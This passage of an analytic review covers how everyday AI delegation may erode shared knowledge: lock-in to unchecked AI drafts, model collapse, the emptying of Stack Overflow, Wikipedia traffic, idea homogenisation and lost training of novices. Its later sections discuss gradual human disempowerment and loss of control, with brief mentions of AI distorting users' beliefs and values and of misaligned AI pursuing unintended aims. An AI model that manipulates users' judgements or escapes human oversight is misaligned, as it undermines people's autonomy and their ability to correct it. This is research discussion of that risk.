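Baumann and colleagues compare this with a world without AI, where average welfare would be 1.6. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because they assume the same force of habit in that world, so people who write poetry by hand also do their busy-work by hand. If people without AI skipped the busy-work, the average would be 1.0.

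Spillover complicates any advice to limit only the harmful uses of AI, because harmless uses can lead to harmful ones. Correcting spelling seemed harmless in itself, but the analyst began by delegating the wording of her report and ended up delegating her judgement. The strength of such habits is an assumption in the model and would have to be measured in real life.

### Unchecked work and lock-in

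In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) blames the loss on people who stop checking what AI gives them. Hila distinguishes five strategies, which the analyst could apply to her report.

| Strategy | What the analyst would do |
|---|---|
| Reflective augmentation | Argue with the draft and keep only the conclusions she can justify herself |
| Collaborative synthesis | Set the aims, then revise the draft with the AI over several rounds |
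| Supervisory verification | Let the AI write, then check the figures and sources before sending |
| Selective offloading | Check closely where a mistake would be costly and let the rest through |
| Instrumental delegation | Send the draft unless something is obviously wrong |

A person can move between these as she comes to trust the AI, notices errors or gets tired of checking. Hila expects people who care mostly about how much they produce to end up at instrumental delegation, because a fluent draft looks right and its mistakes may not show up for a long time.

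When two people each choose whether to check, their choices have the same structure as the analyst's table of hours gained and lost. Hila assumes this structure rather than deriving it from anything more basic.

For a whole population, Hila writes the value of delegating as *P*/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes, and *rn* is a benefit that grows with the number of people, *n*, who work the same way, for example because they share tools. Quality may improve at first as more people delegate, but past a threshold it falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

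People may keep delegating long after that point. Suppose a carefully checked report has a quality of 10 and takes five hours, while an unchecked one takes one hour. The careful report yields 2 units of quality per hour, so someone who wants the most quality per hour does better with the unchecked one until its quality drops below 2, even if they gain nothing from doing what others do.

The result is lock-in, in which people stick to a practice because leaving it would set them back too much, even though another would be better for everyone. Hila borrows the idea from the economist Brian Arthur, who used it to explain how an inferior technology can keep its lead once enough people have adopted it. If all the other analysts send their reports by ten o'clock, a manager will wonder why the careful analyst sends hers at two. If he also can't tell a checked report from an unchecked one, she gets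 no credit for the extra hours. People who would prefer to check their reports therefore give up and delegate like the rest.

Hila does not think this has to happen. A minority who care about understanding or accuracy may resist the trend, and open discussion within a group can create an expectation that people check their work, though merely seeing others delegate tends to weaken that expectation. Institutions can also change the incentives by requiring people to show where their claims come from.

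Hila presents a conceptual model without data, and does not estimate the threshold or show that any workplace has crossed it. The paper is useful mainly because it describes how an AI system with an unchanged error rate does more damage once people stop catching its mistakes.

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, prove that users can become locked in to an AI system when it competes with a forum where people answer each other's questions, such as Stack Overflow for programmers. Braess's paradox is that building a new road can make everyone's journey slower. In their model, a forum is more useful the more people use it, while an AI system goes out of date between rounds of training. A newly trained AI draws users away from the forum, and it can then keep them even as it goes out of date, because the empty forum is no better. In their worked example, a busy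 forum is worth 1 to each user per round, and the AI is worth 3 just after training and half as much each round after that. If the company trains the AI only once, users' total benefit is higher than with the forum alone for the first five rounds and lower from the sixth onward. The most profitable retraining schedule in that example leaves users better off than the forum alone would, but in other cases it leaves them worse off.

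### Is model collapse happening?

The collaboration game depends on AI getting worse as more people use it. The best-known evidence that this could happen comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that training models indiscriminately on AI output causes irreversible defects, as rare kinds of content disappear from what they produce.

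Rare content disappears first because a sample of a model's writing can easily miss it, while common phrases are almost certain to be included. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the phrases a model writes, a sample of a thousand phrases has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A new model trained only on such a sample would have no examples of the phrase to learn from, so it could not pass the phrase on to the next model.

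But developers don't train models this way. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* reports that the researchers discarded the original human text and did not check the quality of the AI text that replaced it, whereas AI companies use AI text, or "synthetic data", to fill gaps in human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable if developers train only on synthetic data, but that they can limit it by keeping enough real data in each round of training.

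In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. In one experiment, an image generator trained partly on AI images became about twice as bad by one standard measure within five rounds, then stopped getting worse. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but another group took the levelling-off in the same graph as evidence that collapse had not occurred. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios by continuing to add new data to the old and improve data quality.

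The kind of synthetic data also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes large-scale tests of a single round of training. Human text rephrased by AI often helped when mixed with ordinary text. Textbook-style material written by AI often made models worse, even when most of the mixture was human text, and the pattern resembled model collapse. Developers can't always tell which kind they have. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) studies Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers filter to train the most widely used models. It notes that the archive's effect on model collapse depends on how much weight developers give it.

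So far, models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, which is strong evidence against any general collapse. A smaller effect is still possible, because models might have improved more with purely human data, and better hardware and training methods could hide the damage. In the collaboration game, *m* is probably low for most tasks today, which would put them in the range where everyone uses AI and benefits.

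Losing variety is a more serious worry than a decline in average quality. A model can get better at typical requests while getting worse at unusual ones, and a test that averages over all requests would not reveal it. Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss the catastrophic predictions but regard the loss of rare content as a real threat. Some computer scientists fear that people's ideas will narrow in a similar way. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a continuous narrowing of ideas, not the shrinking stock of knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues model.

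The collaboration game could also apply without model collapse, because its main theorem holds whenever AI work loses value as more people use it, whatever the cause. For example, a polished AI-written cover letter impresses an employer who rarely sees one, but not an employer who has already read forty. Each applicant who uses AI makes it less useful to the others, even though the AI itself has not deteriorated.

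### Does new knowledge have to come from people?

In the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, only human effort adds to general knowledge. This is no longer true in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kallel and El Louadi give an earlier example from biology, AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein shapes are available to every researcher.

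Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In an extension of their model, AI also produces synthetic data that adds a fixed amount to the stock of general knowledge each period, so the stock can no longer fall to zero. Where it would have collapsed, it settles at a low level instead. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, where the stock began at 5, it would settle at about 2.7 if AI added 1 per period and people added nothing. More accurate personal advice still shrinks the stock because it discourages people from learning.

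This reply is only partial, because it holds AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves. The same progress that improves the advice may produce more discoveries. If AI added 5 per period in the example, it would replace everything people used to contribute. Kallel and El Louadi sketch a version in which AI's contribution grows with its accuracy, and general knowledge can then rise as AI improves. They add that AI could make human effort more productive, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that helps people pool what they know, and find that general knowledge still vanishes in the long run if this benefit does not grow too fast with the accuracy of the advice.

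Which version is closer to the truth probably differs by field. Acemoglu and colleagues say AI can produce real novelty in games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs, because a computer can check the results. Where checking is slow or expensive, they expect AI output to draw on earlier AI output. The Riemann proof therefore fits their account, as does an example they cite, in which AI searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Both also show how much AI can contribute in the fields they exempt.

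The analyst can't use a proof checker to find out why shoe sales fell in March. Someone has to ask the warehouse staff or the customers. An AI agent could do some of the asking, perhaps more patiently than she did. But its findings would add to general knowledge only if the retailer shared them, and a retailer has little reason to tell its competitors.

People can also supply knowledge for reasons the model leaves out. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model learns only to solve their own immediate problem. Real societies include older experts and teachers whose main work is to maintain knowledge and pass it on, and AI advice gives them no reason to stop. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped keep their grandchildren alive and taught them what they knew. Mathematically, these experts and teachers have the same effect as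 synthetic data because they provide a steady inflow that keeps the stock of knowledge above zero, though a small inflow would still leave it low. But they must first be trained themselves, and a retailer whose new analysts never learn to write the report will have no experienced analysts to teach the next generation.

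## What signs are there that the losses are adding up?

If the retailer's analysts stop ringing the warehouse, that alone doesn't mean anyone is worse off. The calls may have been dwindling for years because the warehouse was slow to answer, or the analysts may now find the same facts in a shared database. To show a collective loss, researchers need to find that something people share has shrunk, that AI use caused at least part of the decline, and that nothing has adequately replaced what was lost.

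Researchers have looked for such losses in public knowledge, in the variety of what people write, and in the training of beginners. The evidence is best for public knowledge, mainly because large websites keep a record of every question and edit.

### The emptying of Stack Overflow

When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on Stack Overflow, where volunteers answer publicly, other people who later have the same problem can't find the exchange.

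del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, examined the six months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. The weekly number had been falling since 2016, but only by about 7,000 a year.

Researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not easily access ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, and ChatGPT was still bad at mathematics. After six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to these sites. They call this a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the other sites too. That holds if nothing else drove people away from Stack Overflow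 alone in those months.

Two other results suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Activity fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python, where ChatGPT had the most examples to learn from. It also fell by similar amounts among novices and experts, and votes on posts hardly changed, so ChatGPT was not just replacing beginners' questions or poor ones.

The decline has since gone much further. The table uses annual counts from PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, which reports 1.34 million questions for 2022. The last two columns project what the counts would have been if questions had kept falling at the average pace of 2016 to 2022, or at the faster pace of 2020 to 2022.

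| Year | Questions asked (millions) | Projection at the 2016–2022 pace | Projection at the 2020–2022 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| 2025 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

People asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). These counts leave out deleted posts, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

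The main rival explanation is that Stack Overflow treated newcomers badly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which ran into obstacles such as being closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. This may well explain much of the decline before 2022, and it gave people a reason to leave once they had an alternative. But the site was unfriendly for years while still receiving more than a million questions a year, so unfriendliness alone cannot explain why the decline sped up so much.

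It is less certain how much of the later fall AI caused directly. The comparison with other sites covers only six months, and forums can also shrink on their own, because people stop asking questions once few experts are left to answer. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found no such difference between contributors in the first six months. The experts may have left later, after the number of questions had begun to fall.

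Some kinds of question have nearly vanished. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. The share of basic questions fell from a third before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The researchers conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. However, the number of advanced questions may still have fallen, because the total shrank so much. If the Python shares applied to the whole site, KIberblick's monthly counts would imply about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025.

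### Has anything replaced it?

Stack Overflow denies that anything has been lost. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community argues that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with knowledge disappearing. In the company's 2026 survey, 64 percent of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder questions and using the site to check what an AI had told them. The company adds that its archive helps train AI models, so its users' answers still reach people through chatbots.

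This is a good reply for old knowledge. The archive holds about 24 million questions, and a programmer with a common problem now gets an answer in seconds. But the archive can't help her with a bug in software released last month. AI models may be able to learn about new software from its documentation and code, though KIberblick considers it an open question whether that is enough. AI companies can also learn from their users' conversations, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this knowledge then belongs to the companies.

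Programmers don't seem to have moved their public discussions elsewhere either. *Coding Alone?* examines GitHub, where programmers publish code and review each other's work. It finds that the amount of code a developer produces has become less closely tied to how much she takes part in public, for example by commenting or reviewing. Exchanges between people who had not worked together before also declined, but less.

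There is strong evidence that programmers share less knowledge in public, and that AI is a major cause. Nobody has shown that programmers as a group know less or write worse software as a result. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, calls the declines at Stack Overflow and Wikipedia "suggestive evidence" that AI has hindered the building of collective knowledge. That description is fair, because the data record only what people post and the model is about what they know.

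### Wikipedia has lost readers, but perhaps not editors

Editing has also declined on Wikipedia, which covers far more subjects than Stack Overflow, but the decline began earlier and has been more gradual. Editing of the English edition peaked around 2007. Monthly edits to articles have since fallen by 55 percent and the number of active editors by 69 percent, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), though much of that drop happened long before ChatGPT.

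*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared activity on twelve language editions of Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release, and found a statistically significant fall in page views only in the Swedish edition. But this simple comparison of totals could hide a fall in views of articles that ChatGPT can easily replace.

In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) looked for such a fall in 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020. They asked GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write an encyclopedia article from each title, then measured how closely the result matched the real article. If people were using ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have lost the most activity.

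In their first six months online, the well-imitated articles each received about 29,000 fewer views a month than the others. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but this difference was only marginally significant. There was no clear effect on editing for articles older than ten months.

Activity on the articles that ChatGPT imitated well hardly changed after its release, so these figures don't show a decline. The gap opened because views and edits rose for the articles that ChatGPT imitated badly. ChatGPT may have held back activity on the first group, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it would probably have imitated articles about later events badly, and interest in those events may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI.

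The evidence on reading is stronger for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results. Google introduced them for all US users in May 2024 but did not start adding them to ordinary searches in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to compare search-engine visits to about half a million English articles with those to the same articles in German and French. The English articles lost about 5 percent of these visits relative to the other editions, or roughly 100 million a month. The effect on searches that showed an AI answer must have been larger, since only about 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States and Google did not show an AI answer for every search.

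The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8 percent lower than a year before, according to Pew Research Center. Gizmodo reported that the foundation blamed social media as well as AI. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, doubts that AI is the main cause. He points out that page views and new registrations have been falling since 2016, and thinks younger people have turned away from long articles. He also says that Wikipedia's content has never been better.

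A reader who gets a correct answer from an AI summary of Wikipedia loses nothing, but the articles behind the summary could eventually go without editors. Henner explains that most editors start as readers who notice a mistake and correct it, and that the site raises its money from banners that visitors see. A fall in reading could therefore reduce editing years later, though no one has yet shown that it has. Reeves and colleagues found no lasting change after ChatGPT's release in how much editors discuss articles and set policy relative to how much they edit articles. Because article editing was their baseline, they cannot tell whether editing itself fell. In its review of earlier research, *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) calls the effects on editing "muted".

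### Do people's ideas grow more alike?

AI could also improve each person's work while making everyone's work more similar. Suppose ten retail analysts try to explain a fall in shoe sales. Working alone, seven blame the weather, two blame prices and one suspects that a supplier has changed the sizing. If all ten ask the same AI system, they may write better reports on average but all blame the weather, so that nobody checks whether the sizing has changed.

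In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but these stories were also more similar to each other. Because the researchers chose at random who got the ideas, the AI must have caused the difference.

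Whether AI makes people's writing more alike seems to depend on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with one of two AI models or with none. The essays were more alike when people used a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used an older model without that training. The sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied, which suggests that the similarity came from the AI's text and not from people starting to think alike.

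These experiments test the question only on a small scale. In each group that had AI help, everyone used the same model for a short task. People at work choose between several models and give them different notes and instructions, which could preserve some variety. But people who use AI for years may pick up its habits, and a single session is too short to show that.

Questions on Stack Overflow are a rough check on what happens outside the laboratory, and at first sight they became more varied. A study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, described in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, found that questions combining topics in a new way rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT came out. Han and colleagues likewise found that rare topics grew relative to common ones.

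This is weak evidence against a loss of variety, because when people take routine questions to a chatbot, the questions left on the site will look more unusual even if nobody has become more inventive. The increase that Sharma and Li found also can't have lasted, since by September 2026 the whole site received fewer questions in a month than the increase itself.

A loss of variety is therefore plausible but not established. The experiments rule out older causes of sameness, such as templates and style guides, because those affected people with and without AI equally. But they do not show whether writing or ideas across society have become more alike. Whether such a loss would matter also depends on the task, since it does little harm if many people send the same polite reply to an invitation.

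### Who will train the next experts?

Beginners often learn a job by doing its simplest parts near someone experienced. Much of what they pick up is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down, such as how an analyst notices that a number looks wrong. The economist Enrique Ide argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) that this learning will suffer if AI takes over entry-level work.

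On this account, automation raises output today because experienced staff can do more without juniors, but fewer people learn skills they would later have used and taught. The retailer saves a beginner's salary, while her future employers and the people she would have trained bear much of the loss. Firms therefore automate more entry-level work than is best for society. Ide acknowledges that AI assistants could help people who missed early training, though the same assistants may give beginners less reason to learn.

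The software industry offers some evidence for the first step of this argument. Han and colleagues cite research suggesting that junior engineers, who usually get the simpler tasks, are beginning to find fewer job openings.

However, either of two other factors could have led firms to hire fewer juniors even without AI. US interest rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent in 2023, which made expansion more expensive, and some firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

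We can learn little from programmers' pay about whether the losses are adding up. Han and colleagues found that the extra pay developers earn for knowing a particular programming language fell more for juniors than for seniors in 11 of 17 languages. That could be chance, since a coin tossed 17 times would come up heads at least 11 times in about one try out of six.

Beginners may also lose places to learn outside a job. People new to a technical field have traditionally started with easy problems, and Han and colleagues warn that the drop in basic questions on Stack Overflow may be removing these entry points. KIberblick adds that newcomers used to learn about a subject by reading other people's questions and answers. But they can still read the old posts and ask a chatbot to explain what they don't understand. The drop in questions therefore doesn't show that fewer people are learning to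 program.

Training can also break down without AI. The opinion essay *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* argues that this has already happened in Britain's skilled trades, because employers have little reason to train workers who can take their skills elsewhere. The essay offers no data, but employers have long faced this problem, and it could reduce training in offices too.

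The loss of successors is still a forecast. Ide's argument requires that AI removes entry-level jobs, that beginners don't learn the same skills another way, and that AI can't do the missing experts' work. The available data mostly concern the first step, and they don't settle whether AI is the cause. Becoming an expert often takes ten years or more, and ChatGPT has been available for only four, so a shortage of experts could not have appeared yet even if Ide is right.

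## Could everyday delegation add up to a loss of human control?

Managers at the retailer who close whichever shops an AI system names still sign off on the closures but have little influence over them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could end up in this position. They use the term to mean that people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any sudden takeover. Ordinary reasons for adopting AI are enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone.

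### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they needed them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea spreads only if people pay attention to it.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles. Firms and governments that keep people in them fall behind those that don't, so most of them switch.
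3. People then lose influence of two kinds. Deliberate pressure loses force, since a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. Institutions also lose their own reasons to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.
4. Institutions drift towards other things they already reward, such as profit or their own survival, and AI makes them better at pursuing these.
5. Each loss speeds up the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which weakens the laws and attitudes that protected human jobs.
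6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle to secure even food and shelter.

Much depends on the second kind of influence in step 3, which is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. Workers have received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, so there is no record of how people fare in a rich economy that doesn't need their work. The closest example Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil money instead of taxes. Its rulers can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing out the money, and they have less need to listen to everyone else. The comparison is loose, though. Norway has had oil money for half a century and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before the oil and still taxes wages.

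Step 5 makes the problem hard to fix. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income from the proceeds, people would have enough to live on, but they would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed to tax their earnings.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which people grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. The usual economic statistics would not reveal this shift, because they would show healthy growth.

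### Where the individual user comes in

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational, at every scale smaller than humanity as a whole. By that description, the analyst's delegation on Mondays is part of the process, but that doesn't mean it causes much of the loss.

At work, the firm's choices matter more than hers. By delegating, she shows her manager that the report takes one hour instead of four, but the retailer decides whether to give her other work, cut her job or let the AI choose which shops to close. Even if she had refused, competition could have pushed the retailer in the same direction. Workers have some effect through the skills they choose to learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace, which leaves firms with fewer people to hire and more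 need for AI.

Governments have reasons to adopt AI that don't depend on whether citizens use chatbots at home. They want to keep up with rival states and save money on administration, and some would like to replace officials who might refuse orders with AI that wouldn't.

Individuals have a larger role in culture, because they decide for themselves, without an employer or ministry, whether to have a chatbot as a friend or ask it what to think about the news. Each person who does either can also make it harder for others to avoid AI, because more of the conversation and entertainment around them comes through it.

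*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how delegation could affect politics. AI models carry values from their training and their developers' decisions, and users who treat a model's advice as neutral may adopt those values without noticing. If millions of people consult the same few models, their views could shift in the same direction. But the paper points out that AI advice can also widen people's choices, for instance when they can't afford a professional, so its effect has to be compared with that of whatever they would have relied on otherwise.

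Some personal decisions to delegate also affect institutions. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, predicts that politicians will gradually come to pass on whatever AI systems tell them. He thinks this may help them represent voters better at first. Politicians could come to rely on AI in this way without any parliament adopting it, because each member only has to do what the analyst did. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point more generally, arguing that one person's overreliance has wider effects when it shapes what an institution produces or decides.

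Researchers disagree about where a loss of human control would start. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) begins with AI displacing human labour. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes it to institutions that come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Only this last account gives private users a leading role, and its evidence is weak. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites an essay from 2014, which is too early to settle the matter.

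In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, one expert held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible for loss of human agency, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. But another comment was that basic safeguards leave large gaps if users still delegate poorly.

Firms and governments would probably cause most of any loss of human control over the economy and the state. Even if every private user gave up chatbots, a company could still replace its staff and an army could still automate. Individual choices matter more for what people believe and want, and for whether they remain able to object.

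### What people hand over in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with the AI model Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her view.

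The sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Since it is rarely clear from a transcript what a person truly values, the ratings mostly measure whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment. On value judgements, for example, the rating is mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion and severe if she systematically leaves moral questions to it. In a check against human ratings, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

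The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last row shows a risk factor, which the researchers do not count as disempowerment in itself.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Distorted value judgements** | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Distorted actions** | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
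| **Reliance and dependency** | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

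A smaller number of conversations showed signs that the harm had happened, about 1 in 2,100 for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with some writing, "It wasn't me." The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom disputed the answer. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't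 noticed.

These ratings matter because developers use human feedback to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring systems that Anthropic uses for this, and found that picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but that might only reflect a change in which users gave feedback.

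The researchers suggest that competition links everyday delegation to the larger scenario. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with people who use AI. If these human-AI teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, more and more of the work that shapes the economy and culture will drift from what people value. This is a conjecture, since the researchers didn't measure whether such teams win or what they produce. They also write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

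Sharma and colleagues probably wouldn't have flagged the analyst's conversations. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars, for instance, doesn't count if she has GPS. The analyst can no longer notice a wrong number, which might count because it affects what she believes about the shops, but this loss wouldn't be visible in any single conversation. The study is therefore good evidence that some people hand over personal judgements, but it provides little evidence about dependence at work.

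### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios take too little account of how societies behave. He argues that in the scenario described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, feedback only makes matters worse and the public remains passive. He expects people to organise and resist, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did by striking in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

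Kulveit and colleagues suggest resisting with rules that require human oversight, taxes on income from AI, and social norms against giving AI too much autonomy. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up AI's benefits may fall behind one that doesn't. Duvenaud adds that politicians will promise to protect jobs without a workable way to slow automation.

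Past cases don't show whether resistance would work. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, while the writers won contract terms that limit how studios can use AI. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He leaves open when resistance would succeed.

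Personal reliance could affect the answer. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and thinks people who grow attached to AI companions may also defend the technology. Others may resist it because they feel AI limits their freedom. Someone who can't do her job without AI has a reason to vote against restricting it, even if she would have welcomed the restriction five years earlier.

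*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, raises a different objection, which is that people can deal with the problems as they appear. A sudden takeover might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed it, but a slow loss of influence would become easier to understand as it went on, and people could use AI to help them respond. If everyone stood to lose everything, they would all have a strong reason to act.

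Duvenaud answers that the harm may become apparent too late. He expects goods and services to get cheaper and better first, and people may live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grows. Serious hardship would begin only when something basic, such as land or energy, became scarce. By then people might already have lost the political power to protect themselves.

This answer works only if people lose power well before they feel any harm, and nobody knows how long that gap would be. Better statistics could help people notice the loss sooner. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

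Noticing a loss of control is not enough to reverse it if people can no longer do the work. A government that wanted human tax inspectors back could not hire them if nobody had trained for the job in twenty years. Even if deskilling didn't cause the original change, it turns a policy that people could reverse in a year into one that might take a generation to undo.

The same notes argue that owners and officials would keep legal control. Even if human labour earned nothing, people would still own companies and land, AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would keep their formal powers, and they are few enough to reach agreements. On this view, the more likely danger is that a small group of people ends up with most of the power. For everyone to lose power, AI systems would probably have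 to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims nobody intended.

Duvenaud replies that legal ownership has failed to protect people before. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings kept their thrones but became figureheads. However, the aristocrats and kings lost their power to other people, so these examples support the objection at least as well as they support his reply. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever. He also thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely get partway before misaligned AI or a faster takeover interrupts it.

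For now, the objectors have the better case for doubting total disempowerment. But according to the notes, most citizens could still lose influence once the state no longer needs their work. The analyst, who owns no AI company, would be among them.

The notes also include an argument that handing over decisions may not be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably served their interests might decide better. But someone has to be able to tell whether the AI still serves those interests, which is harder for people who no longer make such decisions themselves.

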